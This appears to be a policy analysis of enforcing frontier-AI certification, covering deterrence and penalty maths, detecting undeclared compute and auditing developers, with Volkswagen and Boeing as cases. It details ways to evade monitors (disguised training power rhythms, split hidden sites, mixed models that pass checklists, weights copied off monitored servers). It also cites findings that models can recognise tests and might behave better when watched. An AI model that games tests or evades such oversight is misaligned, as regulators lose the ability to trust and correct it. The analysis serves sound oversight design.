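Some violations bring in money month after month. A developer might, for example, switch off an expensive safeguard after certification and earn an extra $50 million a month until the regulator finds out. If g is the monthly gain and λ is the constant monthly rate at which the regulator finds such violations, a violation lasts 1/λ months and earns g/λ on average. At a rate of 0.1 a month, the developer's violation lasts ten months and earns $500 million on average. Doubling the rate to 0.2 halves these averages to five months and $250 million.

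The penalty F must exceed g/λ, so a regulator that finds violations twice as fast needs only half the penalty. This is because each month the developer earns g and runs a risk λ of losing F, so continuing is profitable only if g is greater than λ × F. The threshold stays the same even if the model goes out of date and ends the violation after a year. At the slower detection rate, the developer's average earnings would then fall from $500 million to $349 million, and its chance of punishment would fall from 100 percent to 70 percent.

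Skipping a review is different, because the gain comes at the start and the developer cannot reduce its exposure by stopping later. If the evidence survives, the regulator gets a new chance to find it every year. A 10 percent chance each year adds up to 27 percent over three years (1 − 0.9³), and the penalty needed falls from $5 billion to about $1.8 billion. Requiring developers to keep their training and testing records for several years can therefore allow smaller penalties, provided that the regulator may still punish old violations. Delay offsets some of this benefit. If the developer discounts the future at 15 percent a year, a $5 billion penalty due in three years deters it only as much as a $3.3 billion penalty today.

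The chance of detection accumulates in the same way over repeated audits. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices a defect in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a particular defective control is 32 percent in one audit and 69 percent over three.

These sums treat audits as independent, which is optimistic when a developer is hiding something. If one audit missed a violation because the method could not reveal it, the next will probably miss it too. Suppose that half of all violations are invisible to the inspectors' method, and that each year they find a fifth of the detectable ones that remain. They still catch 10 percent of all violations in the first year, but only 24 percent over three years, and they can never catch more than 50 percent. After a few clean audits, a new method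 may be more useful than another audit of the same kind.

### Finding a violation in time

A late penalty deters somewhat less than an early one, and it cannot undo the harm if an unreviewed model helps someone carry out a deadly attack. The threat of a fine can prevent a violation only if the developer takes it seriously and correctly judges the chance of being fined, and it does nothing about a developer that breaks the rules without noticing. Early detection protects the public in all these cases because the regulator can stop the model. A larger fine can replace early detection as a deterrent, but it cannot stop a violation in progress.

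A second problem is that a developer with a decisive lead may be able to pay any fine or ignore it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a similar situation in which two countries agree to pause frontier development but either could secretly continue. In the main example, one country is six months behind the other and would need 12 months to catch up with its paused rival. The rival must discover the secret programme and restart its own before then. If discoveries occur at random at an average rate of m a month, the chance of one within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

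Gan assigns illustrative values to the outcomes. Complying is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and a return to open racing after discovery 1.0. By cheating, a country would risk losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, so it complies if the chance of discovery in time is at least 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32 percent. Monitoring that takes an average of 31 months to discover a secret programme would be enough to reach that threshold, even though the window for discovery is only 12 months.

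But at this level of monitoring, 68 percent of secret advances would still succeed if anyone attempted them. Deterrence would hold only as long as both countries valued the outcomes as Gan assumes. Monitoring would have to be six times as intense to keep the success rate to 10 percent. Regulators therefore have good reason to aim well above the minimum that Becker's condition requires, at least for violations that could end in catastrophe.

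The window also shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep acquiring compute, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. After 24 months the window has fallen from 12 months to 5.7, and deterrence takes about twice as much monitoring as at the start. If the countries start level and any lead is decisive, the window is zero and no amount of monitoring can deter a secret programme.

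A domestic regulator can seize records and order a developer to stop, whereas the countries in Gan's model can respond to a violation only by racing again. But the regulator has less time than in Gan's main example, because American developers have only short leads over one another.

The speed of enforcement could greatly affect whether the hypothetical developer complies. Suppose skipping the review raises its chance of winning a $1 trillion race by one percentage point, which is worth $10 billion. It gets this advantage only if the regulator fails to stop the model within three months, and any later penalty comes too late to matter. Let q be the chance that the regulator acts in time. If the regulator does, the developer loses the advantage and pays a penalty F, so it complies when q × F is greater than (1 − q) × $10 billion.

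If the regulator needs a year on average to find such a violation, q is 22 percent and the penalty must exceed $35 billion. Courts could collect only $20 billion in the earlier example, so no penalty would be enough. If the regulator needs only a month on average, q is 95 percent and a penalty of about $520 million is enough.

The regulator must also be able to act quickly on what it finds. If it still needs one month to find the violation but then needs another month in court to stop the model, q falls to 86 percent and the necessary penalty triples to almost $1.6 billion. A right to challenge a block in court, like the one in the Senate bill, need not weaken deterrence if the block stays in force while the court decides. If the developer can keep using the model in the meantime, a few weeks of litigation may give it enough time to make the violation worthwhile.

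### Developers with less to lose

A penalty that deters one developer may not deter another. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses this problem for institutions such as lenders, whose applicants can either earn a good score or fake one. In its running example, earning a credential costs an applicant 0.6 and inventing savings costs 0.2, so faking costs 0.4 less. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. As in Becker's condition, faking therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 0.4/2, or 20 percent.

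Applicants differ in how much they would lose if caught faking. If faking saves each applicant D and the lender checks all of them at the same rate p, only those who would lose at least D/p are honest. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a lender that pays for its own checks will usually accept the remaining faking, because the applicants with the least to lose are the most expensive to deter.

Five AI developers might each gain $500 million from a violation but would lose different amounts if punished: $20 billion, $5.5 billion, $2.5 billion, $1.2 billion and $400 million. If the regulator punishes 10 percent of violations, only the first two comply. At 25 percent the third also complies, and at 50 percent the fourth does too. The fifth would violate even if punishment were certain.

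A lender can tolerate a few fakes because each costs it one bad loan, but a single unreviewed frontier AI model might cause a catastrophe. As in the race model, one violator also gives the other developers a reason to stop complying. The certification regime might therefore fail even if four out of five developers complied.

Real developers also differ in what they gain. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that an applicant's gain from faking is unrelated to its loss from being caught, but for AI developers the two are probably related. A large company with many products has more to lose, while a struggling one may see a shortcut as its only chance of catching up. If so, a uniform audit rate will tend to deter the developers that were least tempted to cheat. The regulator could instead inspect more often where G is large compared with F, though it would have to estimate both. Publishing the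 minimum rate would also help, because developers respond to the chance of detection they expect, and a secret rate would not deter those who underestimate it.

This is easier because there are few frontier developers. Becker's exchange saves the most money when the police would otherwise have to watch millions of people. Permanent inspection teams at six developers, at $50 million a year each, would cost $300 million a year, less than the hypothetical developer gains from one skipped review. Relying on rare inspections and enormous fines instead would save little compared with the $2 billion of expected harm from a single violation.

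Permanent inspectors still have to look in the right places. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that someone with several ways to cheat stops cheating only when every profitable way has become too risky. Suppose the penalty is $2 billion, and the regulator punishes 50 percent of falsified test results but only 5 percent of unapproved internal deployments. The expected penalty is $1 billion for the first violation and $100 million for the second. A developer that could gain $500 million either way would report its test results honestly and use the unapproved model in-house. More checks on test results would not change its decision unless the regulator also got better at finding internal use.

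## How undeclared training can be found

A large undeclared training run leaves a lot of evidence because it takes so much equipment. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in *Certified Safe*, would occupy about 16,000 H100 chips for 90 days. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers also use as a unit, so a newer chip may count as several "H100-equivalents".) With their cooling, the chips would draw about 26 megawatts, as much as 20,000 American homes. At an assumed $2 an hour each, they would cost about $70 million to rent. These figures use the chip speed and power draw that Parshall (2026) assumes in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. The run also needs people to sell the chips, house them, connect the electricity and replace broken servers, and any of these people may keep records or talk.

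### Chips and their owners

Ownership records are the broadest source, because so few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

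That gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but the limit is very high. A run of 10^27 FLOP spread over two years would need only about 20,000 H100s, or 2 percent of a million. The missing chips probably belong to many owners, but a regulator can't rule out from the records that somebody has gathered 20,000 of them. The records also omit smuggled chips, and a regulator can't tell from an owner's name where the chips are or what they are being used for. Epoch, which looked only for large facilities, has located the buildings that house about 15 percent of the total.

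In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They think a government could probably hide a group of 5,000 chips, but would first have to obtain them.

A developer that rents its chips leaves records with the cloud provider. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud providers to verify who their largest customers are, as banks must, and report high-risk ones. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate how many FLOP a customer used without looking at its code. A run of 10^26 FLOP would appear on the bill as about 35 million H100-hours.

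Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates billing records as usable now and customer checks as feasible in the near term. Software that analyses billing records along with measurements of power and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a training run among several providers, each of which sees only its own share unless they exchange information.

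The larger gap is that cloud records don't cover developers that own their chips, as Google does. Egan and Heim suggested that such companies might keep similar records on themselves, but the regulator would then be relying on the company it was checking. Ansari found that governments with compute thresholds already rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

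Future chips could report some information about themselves, such as their location. To check where a chip is, several servers would send it a message and time its signed reply. The delay limits how far the chip can be from each server. The owner could fake the location by extracting the secret key that signs the replies. A chip could also count its own operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them.

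On-chip reporting is the only remote method that could in principle work at any scale, down to a single chip, but it is also the furthest from being ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread widely. If a programme started now, the new chips would therefore become widespread between 2032 and 2034, and older chips would still be in use.

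### Buildings and electricity

Satellite images show a data centre's cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers, but the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. That much cooling is unusual for a building this small. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

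Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, because an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that the limit rests on this single analysis, and that a careful owner might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would be above the limit. The same run spread over two years would need only about 2,000 chips and 3 megawatts, and satellites would probably miss it.

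Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall considers a site with 16 H100s, the largest that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would leave unregistered. The servers draw about 16 kilowatts and cooling adds 60 percent, so the site uses about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 households. Because a training site runs day and night, its average load is close to its peak, while a typical business's average is about half its peak.

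Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even a site with a steady 100-kilowatt load would blend in with millions of ordinary commercial customers. Parshall has better evidence, which suggests that such steady loads are rare. In a measured sample of buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 percent had an average load above 90 percent of peak in a typical month. If the same share applied to the roughly 943,000 American commercial buildings that average more than 25 kilowatts, a regulator would have about 7,500 addresses to look at more closely.

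Utilities already do similar work. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, a seventh of what the 16-chip site would use. In British Columbia, cannabis growers stole power at sites that Parshall estimates were about as large as a 16-chip one. The utility there compared the electricity entering its local lines with the amount its customers paid for. It credits its wider smart-meter programme with cutting theft by more than 80 percent. But the comparison finds only unpaid electricity, so it would miss a training site that paid its bills as part of a larger business. Utility records would also not reveal a site that ran on its own generator.

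### Searching for a hidden network

A developer could split a training run among many small sites, each drawing power through a larger business's meter, and have the sites exchange results over the internet. The regulator would then have to send inspectors, who can recognise AI servers at a site of any size but need to know which sites to visit.

Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that use at least five times as much power as a 16-chip site and so could conceal one. Inspectors catch the developer if they find even one hidden site. If they visit a randomly chosen share v of the possible hosts, each hidden site escapes with probability 1 − v, and all S hidden sites escape with probability (1 − v)^S. A run of 10^26 FLOP over two years needs 131 hidden sites, so inspectors who visit 2.3 percent of the possible hosts have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A run a tenth as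 large needs 13 sites, and inspectors must visit about a fifth of the possible hosts to have the same chance.

| Training run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Inspections a year | If inspectors overlook half the hidden sites they visit | If the regulator does not know how large the sites are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 | 6,748 |
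| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 534 | 804 |

All these figures are for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years. For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces American workplace safety rules, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

A larger run is easier to find only if the size of each site stays the same. A developer can make a given run harder to find by splitting it among more, smaller sites. With 128 chips at each site, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 18 sites, and the regulator needs 1,627 inspections a year. Moving to 16-chip sites multiplies the number of sites by seven but the number of possible hosts by about eleven. If the run instead used a single site with 2,048 chips, fewer than a thousand businesses could host it, and 329 inspections a year would be enough.

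The estimates assume that every site uses grid power, that electricity data reveal any site drawing more than a fifth of its host's load, and that the meter readings have not been falsified. The main case also assumes that every visit to a hidden site succeeds. The assumption about electricity data is optimistic. Parshall tested a crude screen that flagged lasting jumps in monthly consumption, and it missed 17 to 26 percent of the sites it should have caught. Allowing for those misses roughly doubles the number of inspections.

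Two years is also too long for a developer in a race. Parshall calculates that at today's rate of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months isn't worth starting, because a later run on better hardware would overtake it. To finish 10^26 FLOP in that time, the developer would need about 700 sites instead of 131. By the same formula, the regulator would need about 1,000 inspections during the run, which is almost the same yearly rate as before. A shorter run therefore wouldn't help the developer avoid detection, and more landlords, electricians and technicians would know about it.

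Finding a site does not prove a violation. Under most certification rules, owning 16 chips would be legal, and even the draft treaty would not require owners to register them. Inspectors would have to show that the site was part of a larger training run, for instance from its network traffic or the model stored on its servers.

### Training inside a declared data centre

A known developer could more simply use the chips it already has. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose catching this with a power meter that the operator does not control. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering customers' questions produces no such rhythm. The pace drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues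 borrowed a method from sonar for tracking a signal whose frequency changes.

In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so each data centre would have about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

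In small-scale training experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same performance by 93 to 267 percent. For the $70 million run, that would add $65 million to $187 million, which a developer hoping to gain $500 million could afford. The delay would hurt the developer more, because a 90-day run would take 174 to 330 days on the same chips, and it would probably lose its lead.

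The results come from simulated power data, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre of this kind. Kimpson and colleagues also set out only to distinguish training from other work, which is not enough to enforce certification. Frontier developers lawfully train models all the time, so detecting training at their data centres is not suspicious in itself.

The regulator would have to add up the computing used by every declared run and see how much of the developer's capacity was left over. A developer with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours to use in 90 days, and an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP would take 16 percent of them. For a developer with a million H100-equivalents, the share is only 1.6 percent, which could easily be mistaken for failed experiments and idle time. This accounting therefore works worst on the largest developers. That weakens the reassurance in *Certified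 Safe* that few data centres can handle such a run, because an extra run is hardest to notice in those data centres.

### The easiest way to evade

Better detection of one kind of violation may only push a developer towards another, as in the earlier example of test results and internal use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, testing whether that work meets the rules, accounting for all the computing in known data centres, and checking that no hidden ones exist. A violator needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the one most likely to fail. The regime's overall p is therefore about as high as p for its weakest task.

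Each of the six "layers" of verification in the paper's title is a family of methods, such as on-chip features, power sensors or whistleblower programmes, and can in principle help with all four tasks. When several layers cover the same task, they reinforce one another, and a weak one does no harm. For example, if three independent methods each had a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden site, together they would have an 87.5 percent chance.

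The weakest-task rule is an approximation, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. Developers also care about cost, so they may not choose the route with the lowest p. A company that already owns 100,000 chips, for example, would have little reason to recruit 131 landlords. A developer might also combine small violations, such as by doing half of a run at hidden sites and half in spare time at a declared data centre.

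### From treaties to domestic law

Most of these estimates come from research on treaties, in which the suspected violator is a government. Unlike a company, a government can close its airspace, falsify its utilities' records or put chips on a military base. Scher and Thiergart expect domestic developers to be more law-abiding and less capable of deception than states, and suggest that watching data centres may be enough in that setting.

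Depending on the statute, a domestic regulator could also use powers that treaty inspectors rarely have, such as demanding records from cloud providers, utilities and banks, questioning employees under oath, and searching offices and computers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that research usually leaves a paper trail because researchers need to record their ideas and experiments. The Chemical Weapons Convention does let its members demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

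Parshall's inspection counts therefore probably understate the risk of detection for a known developer that built a hidden network. The regulator could start with the developer's accounts and look for payments for 2,100 chips and for power at 131 addresses, rather than pick businesses at random. Random visits would matter more against a group that the regulator had never heard of, but they would be hard to justify politically, since nearly all of the 2,649 businesses inspected each year would have nothing to do with AI. Parshall points out that American law permits administrative warrants for commercial premises and protects such premises less strictly than homes, but does not examine whether courts would accept a programme like this.

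One disadvantage of a domestic regulator is that its search powers end at the border. A developer could train a model on chips rented in a country without certification, then bring the model home. For this reason, Egan and Heim wanted other governments to adopt the same customer checks.

### Why a fixed threshold erodes

All of these methods look for large amounts of computing, but the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute required to about a third each year, while chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt and 1.3 times as much per dollar as the year before.

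Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOP today and the law sets its threshold there. At those rates, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and would not have to declare it. The 90-day run would need about 1.1 megawatts instead of 26, too little for satellites to spot reliably, and would cost less than $5 million. If the legislature lowered the threshold to keep covering such models, the regulator would have to search for smaller runs. By Parshall's formula, a hidden network would then need about 15 sites instead of 131, and the inspections required would rise from 2,649 a year to almost 22,000.

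Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls. Tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring known data centres remain more effective because both deal with each chip individually, though they become more expensive as more developers come under the rules.

The legislature could instead let the threshold rise with the frontier. The developers with the most compute will usually still have the most capable models, and there will be few such developers to watch. But a model that was dangerous two years earlier would then need no certificate, and many more companies could afford to build it. Baker and colleagues accept that no regime can hold back a given capability forever, but they see verification as a way to examine new capabilities early, so that others can prepare defences before those capabilities spread.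 In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, cheaper monitoring gives them some of this time, as halving its cost keeps the agreement workable for about 32 months instead of 19.

A regulator could slow the erosion only by restricting research on better algorithms, and computing-based detection is of little use for enforcing such a restriction. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models of 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the advances took fewer than eight H100s to develop, which is less than half the size of the smallest site that Parshall considered.

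## How violations inside a known developer can be found

A developer that falsifies a test, switches off a safeguard or uses an unapproved model needs few extra chips and no new building. The evidence is in files, server logs and what employees know, and the developer controls most of it. Chip makers, landlords and utilities can help expose a hidden training run, but they know nothing about these violations. The regulator therefore has to inspect the company from the inside or persuade an insider to talk.

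### What a test result proves

A test only samples a model's behavior, so its result can be misleading even when the developer is honest. Suppose a certificate requires that a model give dangerous help in no more than 1 percent of attempts. The certifier tries 500 prompts and passes the model if it gives dangerous help on five or fewer. A model with a true rate of 1.5 percent violates the requirement but will pass 24 percent of the time, while a model with a true rate of 0.8 percent complies but will fail 21 percent of the time.

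Larger samples make the test more reliable. With 5,000 prompts and 50 permitted failures, the bad model passes less than 1 percent of the time and the good one fails about 5 percent of the time. Rare failures are harder to find. If a model gives dangerous help once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss the problem about nine times out of ten, but a million attempts by the public would produce dangerous help about a hundred times.

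A developer can exploit this uncertainty without inventing any results. If it runs the 500-prompt test on five equally dangerous versions of the bad model, there is about a 75 percent chance that at least one will pass. It can then submit a passing result and leave out the others. The number it reports is true, so an inspector who checks only that number will find nothing wrong.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, look for rules under which developers with non-compliant models choose not to apply. In their framework, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on how its model performs in the test. The regulator sets the terms so that a developer loses money on average if its model is non-compliant and makes money if it is compliant. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance which models comply, because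 each developer knows enough about its own model to decide whether to apply.

If a certificate is worth $1 billion in the 500-prompt example, an application is worth on average about $240 million to the bad model's developer and $786 million to the good model's developer. A non-refundable fee of $400 million would deter the bad model's developer and still leave the good model's developer with an average gain of $386 million. With the 5,000-prompt test, a $10 million fee would be enough to deter the bad model's developer. The developer must pay the fee for every attempt, including those it would prefer not to report. Otherwise, it could pay once and keep trying.

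Singh and colleagues prove that such rules can separate developers perfectly only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. A checklist of several requirements often breaks this condition. Suppose a model must refuse at least 80 percent of dangerous requests about hacking and 80 percent of those about biology. One model refuses 98 percent of the hacking requests but only 70 percent of the biology ones, and another does the reverse, so both fail. If the developer sends each request to one of the two at random, the service refuses 84 percent of both kinds and passes, although neither model is any safer. The regulator could reject all services with scores like these, but it would then also reject a developer whose single model refuses 84 percent of both.

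The approach also assumes that a developer without a licence stays out of the market. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their rules work through incentives and do not physically prevent anyone from deploying a model. A developer that wants a model only for its own research could use it without applying for a licence.

Larger samples do not help if the model behaves differently when it is tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test 83 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The model could therefore behave better when it recognised a test, though this result does not prove that it would. If it did, running ten times as many prompts would only give a more precise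 measure of how it behaves in tests, not in real use, and the developer might be misled along with the certifier.

### Repeated and secret tests

The simplest way to expose invented results is to run the experiments again, but repeating a random sample is much more likely to catch widespread fraud than a single false result. Suppose a developer submits 200 experiments and the regulator repeats 20 of them. The regulator has a 66 percent chance of repeating at least one false result if there are ten, but only a 10 percent chance if there is one. A developer will usually need to falsify only the few results that would have stopped approval, so the regulator should always repeat the experiments that passed by the narrowest margins and choose the rest at random.

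A secret test also makes it harder to prepare a model for particular questions. But once the regulator runs the test on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to record the questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors work in secure environments where the developer can neither watch nor influence what they do. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried such a system with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but so far only on small models that were not in commercial use.

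Neither repetition nor secrecy works if the product can recognise the test itself, as Volkswagen's cars could.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with illegal software in the United States from 2008 until 2015. The software used signals such as steering, speed and air pressure to recognise the official laboratory test, and switched the emissions controls fully on only during that test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory procedure was public and predictable, so repeating it would have produced the same clean result.

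Researchers exposed the fraud without looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions from three cars during ordinary driving, using portable instruments. Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

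Volkswagen held out for another 16 months. It gave the regulators technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the discrepancy. *Certified Safe* recounts that in August 2015 an employee defied his supervisors' instructions and told regulators about the cheating software. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception in September.

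By 2020 the scandal had cost the company more than €30 billion in fines, settlements, repairs and repurchased cars. In January 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. The regulators' refusal to approve new models also supports the argument that a company's need for future approvals gives a regulator power over it, though these regulators could use that power only after outsiders had found the evidence.

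An AI regulator could imitate the road test by buying access to a public model through ordinary customer accounts and comparing its behaviour with the certified version's. To fool the regulator, the developer would then have to fool its customers too. This method would not work for a model that only the developer's own engineers use, because the regulator could not buy access to it as a customer.

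### Records, weights and the model in use

Auditors with access to internal records can find what a reported result leaves out. If a developer ran a test five times but reported only one result, computing logs would show all five runs, and an auditor could ask about the other four. Meeting minutes and release checklists show who approved a model and what objections they overruled. But logs may contain mistakes, and a determined developer could alter them. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors can.

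Access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, lets auditors do more than test its responses. They can switch off its filters to see what it could do if those failed, retrain it briefly to bring out any hidden abilities, and look for signs in its internal computations that it is underperforming. These methods can provide strong evidence of a hidden ability, but they can't rule one out, because nobody can yet read a model's full abilities from its weights.

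The auditor also has to know that the model it examined is the one in use. It can compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from files, because any change to the weights produces a different code. Matching hashes prove that two files are identical, but not which file a server is running. To prove that, the chips would have to compute the hash themselves and sign it with a key that the developer cannot reach, a technique called hardware attestation. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the filters and instructions that surround a model, so a developer could remove a filter without changing the hash.

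Auditors can also compare the behaviour of the certified model with that of the public version. If the certified model refuses 95 percent of a set of dangerous requests and the public version refuses only half, auditors can usually detect the difference with about ten prompts. If the public version refuses 93 percent, they need about 1,500 prompts for a 95 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A careful violator could weaken its safeguards a little at a time, though it would gain less by doing so.

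Continuous monitoring is most useful against dropped safeguards, because a developer that drops one keeps profiting until someone finds out. In the earlier example, a developer earned $50 million a month by switching off a safeguard, and the regulator took ten months on average to find out. If a daily automated check had a one-in-ten chance of detecting the violation each time it ran, the violation would last ten days on average and earn the developer about $16 million instead of $500 million.

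Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each certificate, such as the model version and the safety settings, and downgrade it automatically when one of them changed. This would also catch a routine update that accidentally disables a filter. They suggest reviewing matters that change slowly, such as a company's management, once or twice a year, and reviewing a new release or serious incident when it happens. How large a change should trigger a new review is unsettled. If every small update triggers one, auditors will soon have more alerts than they can examine.

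Monitoring covers only the systems it is connected to. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A developer could copy them after an authorised training run and load them onto unmonitored servers. To find the copy, the regulator would need either an informant or an account of what all the developer's chips were doing.

### The four assurance levels

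Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor can find out independently and how much it has to take on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors can find | What they would probably miss | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed models; differences between documents and practice | Already possible |
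| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; partial access to model internals, computing records, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of tests; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training; secret systems; problems in areas not sampled | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; serious misstatements | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
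| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 |

The later dates depend on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

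At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company tells it, and at AAL-2 it still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, so a competent evader would usually pass either audit. These two levels are more useful against honest mistakes and corner-cutting, which may well be more common. If the outside auditors whom the White House wants developers to hire by 31 December work for a few weeks at AAL-1, they will add little to the chance of catching a serious fraud.

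The main obstacles to higher levels are technical problems, such as building logs that a developer cannot secretly alter, and the difficulty of finding enough experts whom the developer does not pay, as AAL-3 requires. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. Even $5 million would be 1 percent of what the hypothetical developer gains from skipping one review.

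Detecting unapproved internal use requires the most demanding level of audit. At AAL-3, auditors track computing use closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run, but a developer that reuses an authorised model doesn't need one. Only the description of AAL-4 expressly includes secret systems with their safeguards removed, and Brundage and colleagues considered that level infeasible when they wrote.

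### What Boeing withheld

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing, had decades of experience and far more access than an AAL-1 auditor, yet it approved the 737 MAX without learning some important facts about it. The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

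Prosecutors said that Boeing employees misled the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. Two of Boeing's technical pilots learned in 2016 that the MCAS software could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed, but did not tell the group. The group then removed MCAS from its report, and pilots' manuals and training materials did not mention it. JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy* (2021) also describes how the concealment continued while airlines around the world were flying the aircraft.

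Congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld more than this. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four. The pilot called the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing also kept delivering aircraft after it knew that the warning for when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of them.

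The law did not require Boeing to share the simulator result, according to the committee, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. A regulator that wants to know about bad results has to make reporting them compulsory. Otherwise it may be unable to punish a company for hiding its most important evidence.

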